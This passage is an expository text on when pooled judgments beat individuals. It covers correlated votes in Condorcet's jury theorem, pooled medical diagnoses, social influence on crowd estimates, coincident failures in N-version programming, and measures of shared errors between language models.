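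The correlation between two followers' verdicts is c². At c = 0.4 it is 0.16, as in the third row of the table above. The one-factor crowd with that correlation is right 93.8 per cent of the time, while the crowd with the opinion leader is right 80 per cent of the time.

Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's limit still holds if the average correlation between voters is small enough, whatever the pattern of correlations between individual pairs. The share of correct votes is an average of ones and zeros, and its variance is p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, where r is the average correlation of the verdicts. If r shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, so does the variance, and the share of correct votes approaches p, as it would with independent judges.

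If r stays fixed as judges are added, the variance cannot fall below r·p(1 − p). By a standard inequality for how often a quantity can stray from its average, a majority vote of unlimited judges is then certain to do at least as well as a single judge if r is no more than (1 − 1/(2p))². For judges who are right 80 per cent of the time, this limit is 0.14. The opinion leader's crowd loses its advantage at exactly that point, so the limit cannot be raised using the average correlation alone. The majority may still do well above the limit, as the one-factor crowd does at 0.16.

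Three judges are few enough to work out directly. Suppose that each is right with probability p, that every pair of verdicts has correlation r, and that the three have no further dependence beyond what the pairs produce. The majority's advantage over a single judge is then

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)(1 − 3r).

With competent judges this is positive as long as r is below one third. Above that, consulting two more judges makes the verdict worse. In the ten-question example, too, the majority scored below each of its members. A theorem in Kaniovski (2008) extends the point to larger juries of equally competent members. Adding members to a jury whose votes are positively correlated can make it less accurate up to a certain size, beyond which further members help.

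If r is below zero, the last factor in the same formula is above 1, so the majority gains more from negatively correlated votes than Condorcet's formula predicts for independent ones. Kaniovski also finds that negative correlation raises a jury's accuracy and positive correlation lowers it, but a second theorem gives a family of cases in which correlation makes no difference.

### Can both premises hold at once?

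Condorcet's theorem assumes that judges are both competent and independent. Dietrich argues that no single understanding of probability justifies both assumptions, though each looks reasonable and philosophers have often defended them separately.

The theorem requires judges to be competent and independent at the same time. Over all the trials a criminal court hears, a judge is probably right more often than wrong, because misleading cases are exceptional. Once the evidence and discussion in a particular trial are fixed, nothing remains that could link the judges' votes, provided they don't look at one another's ballots. These observations don't show that the theorem applies, because the first supports competence only across the whole class of trials and the second supports independence only within a single trial.

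In a single trial, the assumption most open to doubt is that the judges are competent. An innocent defendant may confess to protect the real murderer, and then most judges will convict. Someone relying on the majority can't rule this out, because they would already have to know the correct verdict to know whether the confession is misleading.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail across many trials. Suppose the defendant is guilty and 99 judges have voted to acquit. The evidence was probably misleading, so the next judge will probably vote to acquit too. If errors were independent, those 99 votes would not help predict the next one.

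The distinction also helps with an older argument over whether discussion before a vote destroys independence. Some writers hold that it does, and others that it does no harm if people then vote alone. Dietrich thinks both are right, given what each means by independence. The discussion is fixed within a single case, so votes can be independent given that discussion, but it varies across cases and so makes the votes correlated.

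Some authors have kept the theorem's optimism by allowing only weak dependence. Dietrich and Spiekermann change the premises instead. They treat votes as independent only once everything that influences more than one voter is held fixed, including shared evidence and theories, and even weather that gives people headaches. (Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independent opinion, and the network of causes among the judges determines which one applies.)

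In their example, a government asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is imminent and prevents them from talking to one another. If the public figures make the banks look much healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will give the wrong answer. Given those figures, the advisers' errors may well be independent, but each adviser is now worse than chance.

The revised theorem therefore allows judges to be worse than chance on some questions, provided that questions on which they are better than chance by any given margin are at least as common as questions on which they are worse by that margin. For instance, questions that 70 per cent of judges get right must be at least as common as questions that 30 per cent get right. Larger panels are then still more accurate, but their accuracy approaches a limit below 1 whenever some questions are misleading. According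 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the limit is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

The one-factor model meets this condition whenever p is above one half, and its floor is the share of misleading questions. But the condition is easy to violate. In each column of the next table, judges are right 80 per cent of the time overall, and their errors are independent once the question is fixed.

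| Judges | 80% on every question | 90% on seven in eight, 10% on the rest | 95% on four in five, 20% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 87.4% | 80.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% |

The middle column meets the condition, and accuracy climbs towards 87.5 per cent, the share of questions that don't mislead. The last column doesn't meet it, because nothing balances the questions on which judges are right only 20 per cent of the time. In that column, accuracy is highest with three judges. Three are already right 99 per cent of the time on the ordinary questions, so adding more helps little, while each further pair makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the trick questions.

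Whether a real panel resembles the middle column or the last probably depends on which questions it receives. A panel that sees every case may well meet the condition, but one that sees only the cases its organisation found confusing gets a larger share of misleading questions, and adding members may not make it more accurate.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that once the limit is below 1, discussion and education matter for improving a group's decisions. If Condorcet's large crowds were infallible, both would be unnecessary, and discussion might even do harm by making people less independent. In the table, the limit rises with fewer misleading questions but not with more judges.

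The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers one possible exception, a panel in which each new judge brings new evidence, as when every doctor runs a separate test on the same patient for a virus. If the tests err independently, given whether the virus is present, enough doctors could come as close to certainty as Condorcet promised, but a faulty batch of test kits would correlate their errors and prevent this.

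## When groups of people beat their best member

When several doctors read the same scan, their pooled opinion is usually more accurate than the average doctor's, even though the extra readers add no new evidence. Beating the best doctor in the group is harder. Medicine is a good field for testing whether groups can do this, because a biopsy or later examination often shows who was right.

### Doctors reading the same images

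In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) used two existing archives, one of 101 radiologists' verdicts on 182 mammograms and the other of 40 dermatologists' verdicts on 108 skin lesions. The doctors had worked alone, so the researchers formed groups afterwards by computer. They gave each group a single verdict, either the majority's or its most confident member's, and compared the result with the group's most accurate doctor.

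A group of doctors' pooled verdict was better than its best member's when the members were similarly accurate, but worse when their accuracy differed too much. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, an account of the study for the general public, adds that this pattern held for different group sizes and for different levels of accuracy in the best doctor.

For three doctors, one can calculate how similar their accuracy has to be. Suppose the best is right with probability p, the other two are each right with probability q, and all errors are independent. The two colleagues outvote a mistake by the best doctor with probability (1 − p)q² and a correct verdict with probability p(1 − q)². The majority therefore beats the best doctor if

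q / (1 − q) > √[p / (1 − p)].

If the best doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, each colleague must be right more than 67 per cent of the time. For a best doctor at 90 per cent the requirement is 75, and at 95 per cent it is 81. Shared errors make the condition stricter. If the two colleagues' verdicts have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, but none with the best doctor's, they need 82 per cent instead of 75 to improve on a doctor who is right 90 per cent of the time. (Averages of two estimates have a similar limit on how far the worse judge can trail.)

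Two earlier studies by overlapping teams appear to attach fewer conditions to this result. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) state in the subtitle of *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* that the collective outperforms the best radiologist. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Combining Dermatologists’ Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer* reports that pooling three opinions was enough to beat the best individual and that the gains levelled off at around ten. The 2016 analysis is more useful to hospitals because they have to make decisions about particular doctors.

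Kurvers and colleagues identified each group's best doctor in hindsight. A hospital has to choose beforehand and will sometimes choose the wrong one, so pooling should compare somewhat better in practice than in this study. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same similarity condition for images of the lower spine, and recommends pooling the readings if nobody knows how good the individual readers are.

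### Pooled diagnoses against a specialist

Reading a mammogram ends in a yes or a no, but most diagnosis starts from an open list of possibilities. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) studied this wider task with 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students write up cases and solve one another's. Each solver gives a ranked list of diagnoses. To combine the lists, they gave one point to each solver's top diagnosis, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third and so on, then added up each diagnosis's points across the group. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three.

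Individuals were right on 62.5 per cent of cases. Groups of two were right on about 75 per cent, groups of five on about 80 and groups of nine on 85.6. Leaving the fully qualified (attending) physicians out of the groups of nine lowered accuracy only to 82.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Scoring by the top three may favour groups a little, since an individual can stop after one diagnosis while a pooled list almost always fills all three places. But groups of nine still led individuals by 19.7 percentage points when each person contributed one diagnosis and the group gave only one. Groups of nine that gave a single answer were right on 70.3 per cent of cases when diagnoses earned points by rank, and on 62.3 per cent when every listed diagnosis counted equally.

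Barnett and colleagues compared groups of doctors with specialists. They couldn't sensibly compare a group with its best member, because more than a third of the 2,069 users had solved only one case. The comparison with specialists is also closer to the choice a patient faces. The 54 specialists were right 66.3 per cent of the time on 166 cases within their own specialties, such as heart cases for cardiologists. Pairs of doctors from outside the specialty were right 77.7 per cent of the time, and groups of nine 85.5 per cent.

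These specialists were hardly more accurate than individuals from outside the specialty, who scored 63.9 per cent, only 2.4 points less. The groups therefore beat individuals about as accurate as their own members, as expected under Kurvers and colleagues' condition. When experts are clearly more accurate, a group of novices needs more members to match them. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, experts were significantly more accurate than non-experts, and it took eight pooled non-experts to match the average expert.

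The size of the gain in ordinary practice is uncertain. Trainees made up nearly 80 per cent of the platform's users, the cases were written for teaching, and Barnett and colleagues had no data on whether better diagnoses would have changed anyone's treatment. But the basic result seems solid. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* repeated the exercise on 1,333 cases from the same platform, using software to match the diagnoses. Single diagnosticians reached 46 per cent accuracy and groups of ten reached 76 per cent, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Collective intelligence can help reduce medical misdiagnoses*.

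### Five good judges instead of one

A specialist's title is a poor guide to accuracy in these data, and a short track record is a poor guide too. Suppose one judge is right 80 per cent of the time and nine others 70 per cent, and all ten take a ten-question test with independent errors. Choosing the highest scorer, with ties broken at random, selects the best judge only 24 per cent of the time. Each of the other nine is less likely to score nine or ten, but at least one of them often will by luck. Even with just one 80 per cent judge and one 70 per cent judge, the test needs about a hundred questions for the better judge to score higher 95 per cent of the time.

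Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The wisdom of select crowds*, proposed a compromise between averaging all the judges and following the one with the best record. Their method ranks the judges by a sign of ability, such as the accuracy of their last few judgments, and averages the top five. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, averaging everyone and following the best judge each worked well in some settings and badly in others. Averaging the top five was accurate across a much wider range of settings.

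Suppose, for example, that a crowd of twenty has five good judges with a typical error of 10 and fifteen weaker ones with a typical error of 20, and that none of them is biased. The table gives the typical error of their combined estimate.

| Whose estimates count | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty | 4.0 | 10.2 |
| The five good judges | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Four good judges and one weaker | 5.7 | 8.1 |
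| Three good judges and two weaker | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| One good judge | 10 | 10 |
| One weaker judge | 20 | 20 |

When errors are independent, the whole crowd of twenty narrowly beats the five good judges, because its size makes up for its weaker members. At a correlation of 0.3, most of the benefit of size disappears, and the weaker members make the crowd slightly worse than one good judge. The five good judges do much better than either. Even if two of the five are weaker judges chosen by mistake, the group's typical error is 9.5, still below that of one good judge, whereas someone who relies on a single judge and chooses wrongly has a typical error of 20.

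Other studies also suggest that past performance can be worth using. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2014) analysed 1,233 judges who forecast almost 200 current events. A model that kept and weighted only the judges who had improved the group's performance did better than an unweighted average. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri asked whether a crowd's skilled members can be identified in advance when luck also matters a great deal. They used data from fantasy football, where players make many predictions over a season. Small crowds chosen on past results beat the large one. Records that long are often unavailable, however, and an employer choosing among forecasters may have only three or four old forecasts from each.

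### Seeing other people's estimates

The groups so far existed only on a computer, and their members didn't know what the others thought, as people in offices and hospitals usually do. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how knowing other people's answers affects a crowd's estimate. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss police had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times, alone in a cubicle, and earned money for coming close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's estimates for others, and nothing for the rest.

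Some guesses were far too high. There were 198 murders, but the average first guess was 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the guesses, so that huge guesses have less influence. The geometric mean for the murders was 174. Across all questions, the ordinary average was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21.3 per cent of cases, but on the logarithmic scale the average was closer in 77.1 per cent.

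When students saw one another's estimates, the spread shrank sharply but the group's error did not fall significantly. The estimates also shifted so that the truth lay nearer the edge of their range. In a group of twelve, the truth is most central when six estimates fall on each side of it. After social influence, the side with fewer estimates had about one fewer than before. The students also became more confident, and anyone consulting such a group would see close agreement around a wrong number.

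But the typical student did improve. If the spread shrank while the group's error stayed the same, the equation that links the two implies that individuals moved closer to the truth on average. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports the same gain in a different task, guessing a proportion. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8 as participants saw others' guesses. Conferring can therefore make members' own answers more accurate without helping someone who was going to average those answers anyway.

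Lorenz and colleagues' result surprised other researchers. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites earlier studies in which showing people statistics or arguments from the rest of the group had improved accuracy. Becker, Brackbill and Centola gave the best-known reply in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned online participants to a decentralised network, where everyone had the same number of connections, a centralised network, where one person was connected to everybody, or a control group without contact. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a dish and could then revise their estimates. The group estimate became more accurate in decentralised networks and less accurate in centralised ones.

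Their explanation depends on how much each person changes their mind. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 95, 130 and 135, an average of 120. If all three see that average and move halfway towards it, the spread shrinks and the average stays at 120, much as in Zurich. If the person who guessed 95 is surer of herself and moves only a fifth of the way, the new guesses are 100, 125 and 127.5, and the average falls to 117.5. The group improves because its most accurate member moved less than the others. If she moved more than they did, the average would move away from the truth.

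In a centralised network, the result depends largely on the person at the centre. Suppose the other two see only the person who guessed 135, and he sees only their average. If all three move halfway toward what they see, the group's average rises to 123.8. With the most accurate person at the centre instead, it falls to 113.8. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd.

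Centralisation can't fully explain the conflict with Lorenz and colleagues, because nobody was at the centre of their groups. Every student saw the same average or the same full list. On Becker and colleagues' theory, such groups should improve if the more accurate students stick to their guesses. They may have done so less on questions where a guess could easily be ten times too high. The group's error did decline slightly in Zurich, especially when students saw only the average, but Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to a quirk of the questions. The ordinary average was far too high and the geometric mean a little too low, so showing students the ordinary average pulled the geometric mean up towards the truth. With only 24 groups in each condition, a modest real improvement could also have failed to reach statistical significance.

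The effect of social influence depends on the starting estimates as well as the network, as *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* argues. When a few enormous guesses distort the average, as in Zurich, a person picked at random is usually closer to the truth than the average is. Giving one person more influence may then help. When guesses scatter evenly around the truth, the average is hard to beat, and giving one person more influence mostly adds error. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that when a crowd is biased to begin with, people shift towards the more common answers and cluster more tightly around the wrong value. It proposes accounting for how much each person resists the influence of others.

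These experiments all let people exchange numbers but not reasons, and talking can add something that averaging separate answers can't. *Whether two heads are better than one is the wrong question* (Hautz, Hautz and Kämmer, 2020) describes an experiment in which advanced medical students diagnosed simulated emergency patients. Students working alone were right 50 per cent of the time, and pairs working together were right 68 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead paired students who had worked alone and took the more confident student's diagnosis, it was right 57 per cent of the time. A further simulation suggested that it would have taken three students working separately to outperform a pair who talked. Hautz and colleagues warn that such comparisons can't show what caused the difference, because a team working together differs from a pooled pair in many ways.

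### When to ask one expert

A single expert is a better choice than a group when a long record on similar questions shows that the expert is much more accurate than the other available judges. A title or a run of recent successes is much weaker evidence. How large the lead in accuracy must be depends on the number of other judges and whether they make the same mistakes. Even a moderate lead may be enough if the others tend to fail together on cases that the expert gets right. When the top judges are close in accuracy, averaging several of them is safer than trying to pick the best one.

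Some questions need an expert even when the group answers most others well. In *Unity Is Intelligence*, Ronzio, Campagner and colleagues (2021) asked medical students and young doctors to interpret ten electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and pooled the answers of three to thirty readers at a time. Pooling raised the share of correct answers by 31 to 61 percentage points on most recordings. On two others, only about one reader in ten answered correctly alone, and the groups did worse than individuals.

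A small correct minority can still prevail in an open-ended task if the wrong answers are spread widely enough. On another difficult recording, only 3.5 per cent of individual readers were right, yet accuracy rose almost in step with group size. When a pattern is known to regularly lead beginners to the same wrong diagnosis, it is better to show it to a cardiologist with a good record on that pattern than to thirty beginners.

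## Why judges who work separately make the same mistakes

The beginners who misread the same electrocardiograms were working alone. Talking can spread an error through a group, but judges who never meet also err on the same cases, often far more than chance would explain. Much of the theory comes from software engineering. In the 1970s engineers began asking several teams to write the same program separately, so that a computer could run all the versions and use the majority's answer. They called this N-version programming and hoped the teams would make different mistakes. Programs are convenient judges to study because a researcher can test each one on a million questions and check every answer.

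### Uneven difficulty

Suppose two programmers work so separately that, on any given case, one program's failure doesn't affect whether the other fails. Across many cases, the programs' failures will still be correlated unless every case is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

They imagine a project that draws its programmers at random from everyone who might have done the work. Let θ, the difficulty of a case, be the share of that population whose programs would fail on it. One randomly drawn program then fails on the case with probability θ, and two both fail on it with probability θ². The overall failure rates are averages of these numbers over all the cases the programs will meet, with common cases counting for more. The average of θ is p, the failure rate of a single program. The variance of θ is the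 average of θ² minus p², so

chance that both fail = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ.

Independent failures would give p² alone. Since a variance can't be negative, uneven difficulty always makes joint failure more likely than that.

For example, suppose that 90 per cent of cases are easy and 10 per cent are difficult, and that 1 per cent of programs fail on each easy case and half fail on each difficult one. A single program fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9 per cent of cases. Two programs both fail on 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5 per cent, about seven times the 0.35 per cent expected if their failures were independent. About 85 per cent of a program's failures fall on the difficult cases, so when one program fails, the case is probably difficult, and the chance that the other has failed too rises from 5.9 per cent to 43 per cent.

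Errors can be rare and still far from independent. In one hypothetical population of programs described by Eckhardt and Lee, no more than one program in ten fails on any given case, and the average program fails once in 5,000 cases. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five such programs would fail less than once in a billion cases. Because some cases are harder than others, it takes seventeen programs to reach that failure rate.

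The result describes the average pair of programs, and a particular pair may do better. For example, two programs that fail on entirely different cases never fail together. But nobody can work out in advance how a pair will do, because estimating the difficulty of each case would take many more programs than any real project pays for. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between two programs and can't just assume that they fail independently.

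### Making different cases hard

Difficulty depends on the method as well as the case. A problem that is awkward in one programming language may be simple in another, and a doctor who examines a patient by touch will miss different things from one who reads a scan. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to judges who use different methods. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B and failure rates p_A and p_B, then

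chance that both fail = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative when the cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than independent judges would.

Suppose a tenth of cases are difficult for each of two methods, and each method fails on half of its difficult cases and 1 per cent of the rest. If no case is difficult for both, the methods fail together on only 0.11 per cent of cases, about a third of the rate expected if their failures were independent. An overlap of just 1 per cent of all cases raises joint failure to the independent rate, and an overlap of 5 per cent raises it to nearly four times that rate.

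Littlewood and Miller's formula allows for negative covariance, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They argue more modestly that if two methods are equally reliable, using both should lead to fewer joint failures than using the same one twice, even if the same cases tend to be hard for both. If the methods are not equally reliable, this advantage can vanish, because the second method may be so unreliable that it fails on most of the first one's hard cases, even if the two methods are very different.

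The guarantee is also limited to systems that fail only when every program fails, such as a reactor with two separate shutdown programs, either of which can stop it. Littlewood and colleagues report that, with a majority vote of three, one can construct examples in which three different methods do worse than one method used by three teams. This happens when errors come in pairs, as in the ten-question example at the start.

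### Twenty-seven programs

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In it, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor, and to report 240 intermediate yes-or-no results. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more, where any disagreement with a carefully checked reference program counted as a failure.

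Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine shared 325 failures, when about two would be expected by chance.

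The programmers' own accounts fit the difficulty model. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, they gave surprisingly similar answers.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students spent several years attacking the experiment. They objected to its classroom programmers, casual development process and 200-case acceptance test, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own later study, with six programs, had produced different results.

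In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the Los Angeles experiments that had published failure rates. They added that the students had done their own testing before the 200 tests, which only decided which programs entered the experiment. On the different results, they could find no sign that the six-program study had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had meanwhile tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

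The reply answers the charge of poor quality well, and the NASA result makes it hard to blame one careless experiment. The reply is weaker on the objection about scale. The programs averaged 554 lines and all solved the same problem, so the size of the excess, ten times in this case, may be quite different elsewhere. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the critics' programs were small too, and they had claimed only that independence failed for the problem they studied.

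Voting still helped a great deal. In a million tests, a single program failed about 700 times on average and a majority of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed about once, so anyone who certified an aircraft by assuming independence would have greatly underestimated the risk of failure. Littlewood and colleagues stress that these are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

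### The same evidence

The students in this experiment had a sound specification, but judges often have to work from misleading material, and a court gives the same material to every juror. Franz Dietrich and Christian List modeled such juries in 2004. In Condorcet's theorem, the truth affects each juror's vote separately, whereas in their model it affects the votes only through the shared evidence. Once that evidence is fixed, the votes are independent.

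Each juror has some chance, better than one half, of reading the evidence as an ideal interpreter would. Even the ideal interpreter reaches the wrong verdict when the evidence is misleading, as when an innocent defendant's fingerprints are on the weapon. Let q be the chance that the evidence is not misleading and M the chance that the majority reads it correctly. Then

chance of a correct verdict = qM + (1 − q)(1 − M).

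The second term covers juries that misread misleading evidence and reach the truth by luck. As the jury grows, M approaches 1 and the chance of a correct verdict approaches q. If the evidence is sound in 90 per cent of trials and each juror reads it correctly 80 per cent of the time, a single juror is right in 74 per cent of trials. The majority of a nine-member jury is right in 88 per cent, and no jury of any size can exceed 90 per cent.

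Unanimity is also weaker proof than it looks. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely before the trial, and that evidence misleads equally often in either direction. If three jurors who are each right 74 per cent of the time vote to convict, and their errors are independent, the probability that the defendant is guilty is 96 per cent. If all three relied on the same evidence, the probability is 89 per cent, and a hundred more votes to convict would not raise it above 90. In that case, a court that takes "beyond reasonable doubt" to mean 95 per cent could never convict on the jury's votes alone. Dietrich and List proved that this can happen with a jury of any size.

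The difficulty model also covers these trials. A trial with misleading evidence has a difficulty of 80 per cent, and the others 20 per cent. But here another witness or a second laboratory test may make a difficult case easier.

### The same wrong rule

Judges with sound evidence can still apply the same bad rule to it. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, several of Knight and Leveson's students wrote programs that measured the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every test that the second failed. Four other programs compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers.

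Programs that share a faulty rule don't always fail on the same cases, because the rest of each program affects which cases trigger the mistake. The cosine rule caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that used it, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight tests. Conversely, Knight and Leveson found that faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs could make both fail on the same input. Comparing judges' errors is therefore a much better way to tell whether they fail together than comparing their methods.

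Shared training is an obvious source of shared rules. Knight and Leveson let the students consult any reference books they liked, because two companies might well use the same ones. However, they didn't trace any fault to a book, and blamed the two mistakes on gaps in the students' grasp of geometry and numerical analysis. Experience gave little protection, as the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that other programs shared.

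Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written in three programming languages by AI coding agents, which ran on models from several companies. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the triangle has an obtuse angle, a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter also contains them. The rule therefore fails only for some triangles, and programs that used it could fail on exactly the same inputs, whatever language they were written in.

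A majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three only 419 times, so voting removed isolated errors but not shared ones. Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data as one possible reason for the shared failures but didn't test it. The students of the 1980s also made mistakes in geometry, although they had no such data in common, which suggests that the task itself causes some of the shared failures.

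Checking each judge's work may even raise the correlation of the errors that remain. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests are better at catching one person's slip than a common misconception. In the critics' six-program study, the 82 faults that testers removed before acceptance included only one identical pair, and the eleven found afterwards included another. This fits the suggestion, but two pairs prove very little. The idea still makes sense, because the person who writes the tests may share the misconception.

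### Hard questions and misleading ones

Eckhardt and Lee define a case's difficulty as the share of judges who get it wrong. This measure leaves out whether those judges give the same wrong answer, which matters a great deal for a panel. Judges are unsure about a hard question and their answers vary, whereas most of them confidently choose the same wrong answer to a misleading one.

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the distinction depends only on whether most judges choose it. In every row of the table, a single judge is wrong on 5.9 per cent of cases. In the last three rows, 1 per cent of judges are wrong on each case not mentioned.

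| Where the errors fall | Two judges both wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of nine wrong | Unlimited panel wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case defeats 5.9% of judges | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 20.4% of cases defeat 25% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 10% of cases defeat 50% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.5% of cases defeat 90% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

In the second row, a large enough panel gets the difficult cases right. In the third, neither individual judges nor the panel do better than chance on the difficult cases. The last row has misleading cases, and going from three judges to nine makes the panel slightly worse. Eckhardt and Lee found the dividing line at a difficulty of one half, as Condorcet's theorem would suggest.

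When a question has many possible answers, a correct minority can still win the vote, which may be why pooling helped on one of the difficult electrocardiograms. Suppose 30 of 100 doctors name the right disease. If the other 70 divide evenly among four wrong ones, none of these gets more than 18 votes and the right diagnosis wins. If all 70 name the same wrong disease, that disease wins by 40 votes. The chance that two doctors are both wrong is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

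One of Knight and Leveson's critics, Mark Joseph, objected that they had counted a vote as failed whenever most of the programs failed, even if the wrong outputs differed. In his view, only matching errors produce a wrong result, since otherwise the voter can detect the lack of agreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails when it gives no answer, and that voting on each output separately gave identical results.

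Which of them is right depends on what the system can do when its judges disagree. A train can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and any difference between their outputs turned the lights red. The trains wait if the programs give different answers on a hard case, but this safeguard fails if both make the same mistake.

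## How often language models make the same mistakes

When two language models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, even if different companies built them. Estimates of how often models make the same mistakes vary widely, partly because some researchers compare only which questions the models get wrong, while others also compare the wrong answers.

### Measures for two models

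The error correlation of two models depends only on their records of right and wrong answers. So does error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues devised in 2020 to compare image-recognition systems with people. It starts from the share of questions on which two models are either both right or both wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain that this share is high for accurate models by chance alone. For example, two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time are both right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent. For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the match expected by chance is

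expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

and error consistency is the excess over chance, as a share of the largest excess possible:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If the two models are equally accurate, this equals their error correlation. Both measures ignore which wrong answers the models give.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) takes the questions that two models both get wrong and measures how often their answers match. With four options, two models that choose at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. This measure doesn't include how often both models get the same question wrong.

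Goel and colleagues designed a measure that uses all of this information. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. A language model assigns a probability to each option, and CAPA uses these probabilities instead of just the model's top choice. Two models that give the options of a yes-or-no question 49 and 51 per cent, and 51 and 49 per cent, choose different answers but hardly disagree. To find the observed agreement on one question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The agreement expected by chance is

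expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the number of options. CAPA is then the excess over chance as a share of the largest excess possible, as in error consistency. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of their accuracy would.

In the next table, two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and are certain of every answer.

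| Questions both get wrong | Same wrong answer on | Error correlation | Agreement when both wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.38 | 0% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.38 | 60% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.38 | 100% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.08 |

In the last row, the models fail together only as often as independent models would, but their wrong answers always match. In the first row, CAPA is above zero even though the models never give the same wrong answer, because CAPA also counts agreement on right answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) object to counting that agreement because someone who adds a second model as a safeguard cares about what happens when the first one fails.

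### When the whole panel is wrong

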